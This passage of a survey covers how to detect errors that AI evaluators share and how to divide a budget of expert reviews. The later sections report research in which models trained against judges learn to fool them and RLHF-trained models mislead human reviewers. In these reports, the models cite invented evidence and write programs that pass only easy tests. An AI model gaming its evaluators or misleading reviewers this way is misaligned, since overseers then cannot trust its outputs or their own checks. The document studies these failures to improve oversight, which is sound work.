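The check reveals less when each evaluator answers the two statements of a pair more consistently. The text verdicts were biased toward "Yes" and often accepted both statements, so the check certified 71% to 98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. Removing the bias lowered the certified share to 30% to 78%. Mass-mean probes trained on both statements of each pair had learned to give opposite answers. On BoolQ, 73% of their false agreements were shared flips, and the check certified only 5%. Training the probes on one statement per pair raised the certified share to 20%. A developer who trains evaluators not to contradict themselves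 may therefore get a lower bound near zero while many shared errors remain.

Gorbett and colleagues also calculated how often statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. After removing the bias toward "Yes", they found a rate of 8% to 37% for a typical pair across RTE, BoolQ and IMDB. The check could guarantee only a lower bound of 2% to 11%.

It also requires pairs of statements that are exact opposites. If both statements can be true, an evaluator may correctly accept both, and the guarantee no longer holds. A team can run a similar test on judges that compare two answers by swapping the order of the answers, since a judge that always picks the first one contradicts itself. But a score, such as "this essay deserves a 7", has no obvious opposite.

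### Ranking the claims that both evaluators accept

To find individual errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both models. It learned to separate true claims from false ones among those that both probes accepted. On claims it had not seen, its average AUROC was 0.82 with mass-mean probes.

If two evaluators agree on 1,000 claims and experts can read 100 of them, the 100 chosen by the detector would contain 31 to 48 errors, compared with 5 to 18 in a random 100. On Geometry of Truth, the detector's top-ranked tenth of claims contained 78% of all false agreements. The comparison covers four datasets and leaves out RTE, which had too few false agreements to score.

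The detector did not depend on any pattern specific to errors that two models share. It performed slightly better with activations from only the better model than with activations from both. Ordinary logistic probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the same task. A team with enough labels to train a detector would probably gain more by using them to train a better evaluator.

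The detector also did well partly because the probes it was checking were weak. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 when the evaluators were the more accurate logistic probes.

### On a new dataset

A team that sends outputs to experts usually has few labels for the new task, so the detector would have to learn from other tasks. Gorbett and colleagues trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC averaged about 0.65 and was 0.83 on IMDB. On TruthfulQA, however, 40% of the outputs in the detector's top-ranked tenth were errors, hardly more than the 36% expected from random review.

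In 67 of 428 combinations, the transferred mass-mean detector did worse than chance. The lowest AUROC was 0.11, meaning the detector ranked the true claim as more suspicious in about 89% of pairs of one true and one false claim. Experts who followed its ranking would have found fewer errors than by picking claims at random, and they would have needed labels from the new task to discover this.

A simpler score needs no detector. Each probe gives a claim a score between 0 and 1 and accepts it above 0.5. The *margin* is the distance from 0.5 of the less certain probe:

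margin = min(|b₁ − 0.5|, |b₂ − 0.5|)

If the probes give one claim 0.95 and 0.58, its margin is 0.08. If they give another 0.80 and 0.75, its margin is 0.25, so experts would read the first claim before the second. Among the tenth of agreed claims with the smallest margins, 23.2% were false, compared with 10.2% of all agreed claims. Ranking claims by margin beat chance in every combination tested, with an average AUROC of 0.71 for mass-mean probes and 0.77 for logistic ones.

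Gorbett and colleagues call the score label-free because the ranking itself uses no labels. But the probes were trained on labelled claims from the same dataset, so a team with a new task might do worse. When the researchers computed the margin from the models' text verdicts instead, the average AUROC on the four datasets was between 0.53 and 0.69.

### A risk score for panel verdicts

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong. Their method, *Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk* (SCUR), uses the judges' verdict probabilities and, where available, their answers to altered versions of the question. The alterations include swapping the order of the two answers being compared and telling the judges to apply the rubric more strictly.

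SCUR first fits a statistical model to the probabilities. For item i, judge j and condition c (the original question or one of the altered ones), the log-odds that the judge picks answer A are

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

q_i is the panel's underlying preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is the judge's general leaning toward answer A. The altered condition shifts all judges by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc. The panel's preference can differ from true quality, so if every judge prefers the worse answer, q_i points to that answer.

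To predict one judge's verdict on an item, SCUR estimates q_i from the other judges alone. It then calculates three signals:

- *Ambiguity* is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the panel has no clear preference.
- *Mismatch* compares each judge's own probability with the prediction from the others.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the altered conditions shift the predicted probabilities.

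Cross-entropy measures the mismatch. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 95% and the others predict 90%, the cross-entropy is 0.22. If they predict only 30%, it is 1.16. It is also fairly high, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%, so this signal reflects a judge's own uncertainty as well as conflict with the other judges.

SCUR converts each signal to a percentile z among unlabelled reference items, then combines them:

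risk = 1 − [(1 − z_ambiguity)(1 − z_mismatch)(1 − z_sensitivity)]^(1/3)

In one of Ba and colleagues' examples, four of five judges chose the wrong answer. The three percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, so the risk was 1 − (0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167)^(1/3) = 0.955. In another, every judge chose the wrong answer, so a disagreement flag would have missed the item. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482, but sensitivity was close to 1, which raised the risk to 0.967.

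### How SCUR does when the judges agree

Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with four simpler measures of uncertainty on five benchmarks. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong majority verdicts, including disputed ones:

| | SCUR | Average probability | Vote split | Dawid–Skene | Individual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.673 | 0.647 |
| HaluEval | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.718 |
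| MMLU | 0.794 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.693 |
| LLMBar | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.498 |
| LLMEval² | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.603 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.673 | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.632 |

HaluEval and MMLU had no altered inputs, so SCUR used only ambiguity and mismatch there. It beat the best simpler measure by less than 0.01 on these two benchmarks and by 0.014 to 0.029 on the other three. This suggests that the altered inputs help, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

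On items where at least 80% of the judges chose the same answer, SCUR again had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks. Ba and colleagues then compared only items with identical votes, where the same judges had supported the same answer. SCUR's AUROC was 0.693, so it gave a wrong verdict a higher risk than a right one in about 69% of these comparisons. Average probability scored 0.610 and individual confidence 0.621. The vote split and Dawid–Skene scored 0.5 because they use only the votes, which were identical. This test also includes identical split votes, so it doesn't measure performance on unanimous errors alone.

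A third test used only items on which the panel's average confidence was at least 80%. SCUR's AUROC was 0.676 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.596 for the best alternative. On LLMBar it was 0.539, close to chance. LLMEval² had only three to five errors in each test.

These improvements are modest. If a team accepted the half of verdicts with the lowest SCUR risk, an average of 14.7% of them would still be wrong, compared with 17.4% if it chose them by average probability. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity can stay low when judges confidently share an error, and that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

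### Wrong answers that survive rewording

Altering an input exposes an error only if the answer changes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often wrong answers stay the same. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer questions from financial exams and company reports, rather than judge answers. They then altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, rephrasing the question, translating it or adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind of change.

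About 10% of the 23,170 combinations of question and change had answers that varied enough to score below 0.8 for consistency. This tenth contained 40% of the errors, nearly four times as many as a random tenth would. The other 60% were in the consistent group, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Requiring perfect consistency would still have missed about 58% of all errors.

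A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A probe trained on the second model's activations detected the first model's consistent errors much better than earlier methods did. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana instead calculate a correctness signal from a second model's predictions as it reads the first model's answer. Their method needs no labels, and the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

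Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models erred independently. Rewording the questions or switching between these two models would not have exposed these errors.

### Giving the judges a reference

Judges may share an error because they all lack the same fact, and a reference text can supply it. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gave three small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families short factual claims altered to contain a wrong number or name. Without a reference, the judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number and 3.1% of those with a wrong name, counting only claims that GPT-4o could recognize as false. When the judges also read the relevant evidence, they unanimously accepted none.

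Such altered claims are an easy case because the evidence directly contradicts the changed word. For scientific claims contradicted by a published abstract, cases in which all evaluators wrongly accepted the claim fell from 10 of 190 to none.

Zhou and Lin then compared ways of choosing which claims to check against a reference. On a set of claims with altered numbers, the panel's majority accepted 43% of the false ones. Checking only disputed claims reduced this to 20%, and the judges had unanimously accepted all the false claims that remained. Checking every claim that the majority accepted caught all the false ones and took about half as many judge calls as checking everything, but it did not recover the 42% of true claims that the majority had wrongly rejected.

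They recommend this policy only when a labelled sample shows that the judges tend to accept the same false claims. A team that skips the labels, or doesn't repeat the test after the claims change, could wrongly conclude that agreement is safe.

References also have to contain the right evidence. When a simple keyword search supplied three sentences for each scientific claim, false acceptances fell from 21% to 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to 33%. References can also cause judges to miss other errors. The panel's majority accepted 4 of 300 self-contradictory claims without references and 42 with them.

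### Where the extra information comes from

Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal shared error. These methods are consistent with that proof because each adds either information about the truth or an assumption about where errors occur.

| Method | What it adds to the scores or votes | Shared errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite | The logical fact that exactly one is true | Consistent ones |
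| Detector or truth probe | Activations and labels | Ones unlike those in the labelled data |
| Margin score | The probes' distance from their thresholds | Confident ones |
| SCUR | Verdict probabilities and altered inputs | Confident ones that survive the alterations |
| Reference check | Outside evidence | Ones the evidence doesn't settle |

Activations contain far more information than a score, but a probe still needs labels to learn which patterns go with false claims. The margin score and SCUR rank agreed verdicts without further labels, relying on the assumption that errors tend to come with hesitation or sensitivity. This was usually true on the benchmarks, where the researchers had labels to check it, but the scores alone don't show whether it still holds on a new task.

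The proof also applies to altered inputs, since they only produce more scores. A shared preference for long answers would stay hidden if it were equally strong in either answer order and under every rubric.

### Outputs trained to win approval

The experiments above all used existing claims and answers, but a model trained against its evaluators can learn to produce exactly the errors they share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested judges on such outputs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model judged the answers without an answer key, and training then favored the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still about 20%.

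Zhou then gave the answers to a panel of three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which accepted an answer only if all three approved. In the mildest of three runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 44% before training to 55% afterwards. The average across the runs was 65%. Training directly against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers even more, from 41% to 73%, and raised that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Sending only disputed answers to experts would have missed every wrong answer that the panel accepted.

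A small change to the judge's task, requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing, worked much better. The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution before deciding. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though it could see the answer it was judging throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had solved the problem gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

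Zhou explains this with a simple bound. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ judge's own error rate on those problems

The Qwen judge's own error rate was about 7%. When Zhou used this procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model no longer learned to fool it.

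The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though. In a test on programming tasks, writing its own solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The procedure also needs final answers that a program can match, which essays and medical advice don't have. On hard questions with one tempting wrong answer, a judge working independently might still choose that answer.

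Open-ended outputs are still harder to check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the separate "gold" judge used as the standard. Their outputs reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. A stronger judge can therefore be an unreliable standard for writing from models trained against a judge.

Watching how outputs change during training may help. Wang and colleagues trained models against judges with known biases and built an automated detector that looks for reward hacking in the raw training outputs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in experiments with such biases, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which hacking occurred. A team can use such flags to decide which training runs to distrust, but experts still have to decide which outputs from those runs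 to read.

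## How should a fixed number of expert reviews be divided?

Even with a good way to rank outputs, a team has to decide how to divide its reviews between outputs the evaluators disagree on and outputs they agree on. Reviewing disputed outputs usually corrects more mistakes, but the team has to review some of both to learn how often the evaluators are wrong.

### One hundred reviews for 1,000 verdicts

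Kohli's nine judges gave unanimous verdicts on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority verdict was wrong on about 251 of them. Suppose experts can review 100 verdicts and always recognize a wrong one.

| 100 reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 28 | 4.5 points |
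| 70 disputed, 30 unanimous | 29 | 4.3 points |
| 90 disputed, 10 unanimous | 34 | 4.5 points |
| All disputed | 37 | No estimate possible |

Reviewing only disputed verdicts finds about a third more errors than random review, but it gives the team no information about the 319 unanimous verdicts. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 25%, if those verdicts are all right, to 57%, if they are all wrong.

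The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate of 28%. With a split sample, the team estimates the error rate in each group separately and weights it by the group's share of all verdicts. The variance of the result is

(share disputed)² × p_d(1 − p_d)/n_d + (share unanimous)² × p_u(1 − p_u)/n_u

where p is a group's error rate and n is the number of reviews in it. For 70 and 30 reviews, this is 0.681² × 0.369 × 0.631/70 + 0.319² × 0.091 × 0.909/30 = 0.0018, and the square root is 4.3 points. (All the standard errors here would be about 5% smaller if they took into account that the experts review a tenth of the whole set.)

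The 70–30 split finds hardly more errors than random review because a random hundred would already contain about 68 disputed verdicts. A 90–10 split finds 34 errors and estimates the overall error rate as precisely as random review, but it checks only ten unanimous verdicts. Although 9% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, there is almost a 40% chance that those ten contain no errors, and the team might then conclude that unanimous verdicts are safe to trust. With 30 checks, the chance of finding no errors is about 6%.

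### When training moves the errors

Most of the errors in Kohli's data were among the disputed verdicts, but this can change once a model trains against its evaluators, as in Zhou's experiment. In an invented example of this change, 20% of 800 unanimous verdicts are wrong, as are 30% of 200 disputed ones.

| 100 reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated overall error rate |
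|---|---|---|
| All random | 22 | 4.1 points |
| 70 disputed, 30 unanimous | 27 | 5.9 points |
| 22 disputed, 78 unanimous | 22 | 4.1 points |
| All disputed | 30 | No estimate possible |

Reviewing only disputed verdicts still finds the most errors per hundred reviews, but reviewing all of them would now catch at most 60 of the 220 errors, compared with 251 of 280 in Kohli's data. Based on these reviews alone, the overall error rate could now be anywhere from 6% to 86%.

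Between the two cases, the number of wrong unanimous verdicts rises from 29 to 160. Experts who read only disputed verdicts would not see this increase. They might think the evaluators had improved, because the number of disputes falls from 681 to 200 and the error rate among them falls from 37% to 30%.

The most precise estimate comes from giving each group a number of reviews proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

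This means reviewing 78 disputed and 22 unanimous verdicts for Kohli's panel, and the reverse in the invented case. The team doesn't know the error rates in advance, so it has to start with a guess or a small pilot. Checking 30 unanimous verdicts would turn up about three errors in Kohli's data and six in the invented case, too small a difference to tell the two apart reliably.

### Weighting the reviews

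If experts review some outputs more often than others, the error rate in their sample is a misleading estimate of the overall rate. With the 90–10 split, they would find about 33 errors among the disputed verdicts and one among the unanimous ones. That is 34% of the verdicts they reviewed, but only 28% of all verdicts are wrong.

*Inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952, corrects this. If an output had a probability π of being chosen for review, its label counts 1/π times:

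estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π over the errors found

Each disputed verdict had a 90/681 chance of review, so each error found in that group represents about 7.57 errors. Each unanimous verdict had a 10/319 chance, so each error found in that group represents 31.9. The reviews found 33 errors among the disputed verdicts and 1 among the unanimous ones, which gives an estimate of 33 × 7.57 + 1 × 31.9 ≈ 282 errors, or 28% of the 1,000 verdicts.

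The weighting works because an error with a 10% chance of review appears in one sample out of ten and counts ten times when it does, so it adds one error on average. An error with no chance of review never appears, and no weight can make up for that. If a disagreement flag sends experts only disputed outputs, undisputed outputs have no chance of review.

Giving unanimous verdicts a tiny chance of review isn't much better than giving them none. If experts reviewed 99 disputed verdicts and one unanimous verdict, that one label would stand for all 319 unanimous verdicts. The estimated overall error rate would be about 25% if that verdict was right and about 57% if it was wrong, which are the two ends of the range the team faced without reviewing any unanimous verdicts.

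The probabilities also have to be known. If experts browse the agreed outputs and pick those that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can't weight the results because nobody knows how likely each output was to be picked.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose experts check n randomly chosen agreed outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small,

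upper limit ≈ 3/n

Thirty checks that find no errors therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free checks, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Clinicians cost $9.17 per response in the study by Williams and colleagues, so at that rate the checks would cost about $2,750 and $27,500.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of outputs, so the same 300 are enough for ten thousand outputs or ten million. But a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong outputs in ten million.

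The rule applies only to the group from which the team drew its random sample. A team that checks 300 disputed outputs and finds no errors can't conclude anything about agreed ones. It also can't draw conclusions about all agreed outputs by checking only those that a risk score ranks as most suspicious, because the score could miss errors in the rest. The team needs a new sample whenever the evaluators or the model that writes the outputs changes.

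### Combining judge scores with human labels

So far, the evaluators have only helped to choose what experts read. Their scores can also make an estimate more precise. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a *two-stage design* for estimating the average rating that experts would give to a set of outputs. In the first stage, a judge rates all N outputs. In the second, experts rate a sample of n, and each output has a known probability π of being in that sample. The estimate is

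average judge rating + (1/N) × sum over reviewed outputs of (expert rating − judge rating)/π

Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, and experts review a random 100 of the 1,000. They find that eight accepted answers are wrong and three rejected ones are right. Because the experts reviewed one answer in ten, each correction counts ten times, and the estimated number of right answers is 800 − 80 + 30 = 750. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because it uses a random sample to correct for the judge's errors.

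Kim also calculates how many expert reviews such a design needs. Let n* be the number of randomly chosen reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Solved for n, the formula is

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²))

If n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, then 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of expert reviews needed to 65. More judge ratings can't reduce it below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the experts still need to do all 200.

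The judge may predict experts better on some kinds of output than on others. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's predictions have an R² of 0.8 on 500 outputs and 0.3 on another 500. The smallest design that matches the precision of 200 ordinary reviews has experts read 33 of the first 500 and 61 of the second, 94 in total. A poor split of 150 and 45 takes 195 reviews to reach at least the same precision. But by Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take only about 101, so avoiding a bad split matters more than finding the best one. Kim's largest reported saving over equal rates is 12.9%.

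By the same measure, disagreement is a weak predictor of error in Kohli's data. Whether a verdict was disputed explains only about 8% of the variation in whether it was wrong. A team that used this information well could estimate the error rate as precisely with about 92 reviews as with 100 reviews without it. The exact vote split, from 9–0 to 5–4, would explain about 13%.

The team has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the team will plan too few reviews. Kim also treats expert ratings as the truth.

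### Choosing outputs by expected error

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the same kind of estimate but let the review probability vary from one output to the next. They prove that the best probability is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on that output, or more exactly to

√(expected squared difference between the true label and the prediction)

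If every wrong verdict is off by the same amount, a verdict's chance of being reviewed should be proportional to the square root of its chance of being wrong. In Kohli's data, 36.9% of disputed verdicts and 9.1% of unanimous ones are wrong. Since √0.369 is about twice √0.091, each disputed verdict should be about twice as likely to get a review. Disputed verdicts are also about twice as common, so about 81 of every 100 reviews would go to them and 19 to unanimous verdicts.

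In practice, nobody knows the expected errors, so the method relies on the model's own uncertainty or on a second model trained to predict its errors. Zrnic and Candès warn about cases where the estimated uncertainty is close to zero but the error is large, as happens with a confident shared error. Experts are then very unlikely to review the output, and if they do, its very large weight distorts the estimate.

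Their remedy is to mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with equal ones:

π = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based probability + τ × (budget / number of outputs)

If a disagreement flag alone set the uncertainty-based probabilities, every unanimous verdict in Kohli's data would initially have no chance of expert review. Setting τ = 0.5, Zrnic and Candès's default when labels arrive one at a time, would raise that chance to 5%. About 84 of 100 reviews would go to disputed verdicts and 16 to unanimous ones. Experts would find about 32 errors, three or four more than with the 70–30 split, and the standard error would be the same, about 4.3 points.

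Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research. They report that it can need over 80% fewer labels than a method that uses no model. That reduction comes from both using the model's predictions and choosing what to label, so it overstates the benefit of better selection alone.

Two later papers adapt the method. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) uses data to choose among sampling rules with the same budget. The original method matches the number of labels to the budget only on average, while *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) deals with samples of a fixed size.

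### Why a judge often saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on such savings. A team wants to know how often a new model's answers are right. It has a judge's yes/no verdicts on many answers and expert labels on a random sample of them. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', no unbiased estimate can get more out of the labels than if there were

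1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many of them. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers (and at least half the time). In that case, the judge can at best double the value of each label.

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge gives the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers, how much the judge helps depends on which 100 verdicts it gets wrong.

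| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | 100 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| It rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, the judge shares all of the model's errors. It accepts all 1,000 answers, so its verdicts are useless for the estimate even though 90% of them are right. A high agreement rate between a judge and experts therefore doesn't show that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed.

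Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest factor by which an AI judge could reduce the number of expert reviews needed, using models from 2023 and 2024 on two benchmarks. The factor was below two in nearly every case, and often much lower. The main exception was a top model judging a much weaker one. The factor rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

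The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. For example, it rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. The limit applies when experts label a random sample, so choosing outputs more cleverly could help, although Dorner and colleagues found that dividing outputs into groups rarely exceeded a factor of two. Kim's example with R² = 0.7 would be unattainable for right-or-wrong scores unless the judge is better than the model. Developers testing their strongest model may not have such a judge.

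### Three purposes, three ways to divide the reviews

The best division of 100 reviews depends on whether the team wants to correct verdicts, measure the error rate or improve the evaluators.

| Purpose | Which outputs to review | For Kohli's 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong verdicts | Those most likely to be wrong | 100 of the 116 verdicts with a 5–4 vote |
| Measure the error rate | Some from every group | 78 disputed, 22 unanimous |
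| Improve the evaluators | Those whose labels change later verdicts most | Unknown without an experiment |

Targeted review works well for correcting errors. Of the verdicts with a 5–4 vote, 53% were wrong, so experts who reviewed 100 of them would correct about 53 errors, almost twice as many as with random review. At $9.17 per review, each corrected error would cost about $17, compared with $25 among all disputed verdicts and $101 among unanimous ones. Some of these corrections would be debatable, since people disagreed about many of the items too. If some errors do more harm than others, a team can rank verdicts for review by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would cause. A unanimous verdict about a drug dose might then come before a disputed one about style.

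When expert reviews are used for retraining, neither the error rate nor disagreement is enough to decide which items to review, and the best choice can also depend on the size of the budget. On real human labels, Lail's ranking by estimated ignorance was no better than ranking by total uncertainty at small budgets, but its advantage grew with the budget. In a simulation where items differed only in how many labels they already had, ranking by total uncertainty lost about a third of the possible improvement.

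A team with more than one purpose can set aside a small random sample for measurement and use the remaining reviews on the most doubtful outputs. It should not retrain the evaluator on the random sample and then measure its error rate with the same labels, because the evaluator would appear more accurate on those outputs than on new ones.

### Using disagreement to improve the instructions

Expert labels can also improve the written instructions that evaluators follow, which would help them judge every later output. He, Zhou and colleagues (*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, 2026) tried this in a project that classifies what tutors do in mathematics lessons. The instructions, called a codebook, define 29 kinds of tutoring move. Two education experts had written a first version by January 2026 and revised it until July, labelling 4,032 tutor utterances along the way.

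He and colleagues gave the January version to six language models from different companies and had them label 6,595 other utterances. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the six votes divided by its maximum, so the score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all give different labels. A split of three votes for one label, two for another and one for a third scores 0.56.

The experts then helped improve the January version in three ways. They edited revisions that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, answered questions that it wrote about the disputed cases, or labelled disputed utterances themselves and explained their reasons. For the second and third methods, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions from the experts' input. The six models then applied each version to the 4,032 utterances the experts had labelled.

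| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 53.4% | – |
| Experts edit the model's revisions (better of two versions) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions (best of four versions) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed utterances and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own July version | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

In the most successful method, each expert gave only 60 labels, with reasons. For each of 12 tutoring moves, He and colleagues picked ten utterances that the models had confused with as many other moves as possible, and used the entropy score to break ties. The experts didn't see the models' labels.

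The gain was largest for the ten moves with the most disagreement, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.30 to 0.57. For the ten moves with the least disagreement, it rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Labels on disputed cases can therefore improve verdicts on kinds of output that evaluators rarely dispute, although these results don't show whether the labels corrected any unanimous errors.

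The comparison of three hours with 300 is weaker than it looks. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, and they had finished that work before they spent three hours on the disputed cases. They may have needed the earlier work to explain their reasons so well. More importantly, none of the methods compared had experts label and explain randomly chosen utterances, so the good result could come from the written reasons rather than from choosing disputed cases. The study also covers only one project and two experts.

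### When experts are fooled

All the calculations above assume that experts recognize every error. Training a model on human approval may make its errors harder to recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

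The models hardly became more accurate, but reviewers approved more of their wrong outputs:

| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's answers cited invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. Its programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

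In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and they saw no reward hacking.

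They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people but think the experiment exaggerates the effect. The results on story questions are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they show what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on being correct.

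Missed errors affect every way of dividing the reviews. If experts approve 48% of wrong outputs, as the reviewers did with programs after training, then reviewing 100 of Kohli's disputed verdicts would find 19 errors instead of 37. The 3/n rule changes as well. If experts catch a share c of errors, the upper limit after n clean checks is

3 / (n × c)

If experts catch only 52% of errors (c = 0.52), 300 reviews that find no errors show that the error rate is probably below 1.9%, rather than below 1%. The team may not know c, and it could be lower for outputs the evaluators agree on, because experts may also miss an error that every evaluator missed.

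*Blind review* keeps experts from being influenced by the judges' verdicts or by how an output was selected. Experts who know that nine judges accepted an output may trust the judges, and those who know that a flag selected it may look harder for a fault. A team can hide the verdicts and mix disputed and agreed outputs in random order. The most successful method from He and colleagues hid the models' labels, but it differed from their other methods in too many ways to show whether hiding the labels helped.

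Blind review can't protect experts from an output that is misleading in itself. Reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study didn't know which outputs came from the trained model, and they still approved more of its mistakes. They weren't careless, since they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

An automatic check doesn't depend on how convincing an output looks. In the programming task, the problems came with an average of 34 tests each, which exposed errors that the reviewers' own tests had missed. Where such a check exists, a team can run it on every output, agreed or disputed, and save its experts for what the check can't cover. The team can also add outputs that the check has shown to be wrong to the experts' queue and count how many they catch to estimate c. The check then serves as a second anchor if its mistakes are independent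 of the experts'.

However, the team should keep some of the tests out of training. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.
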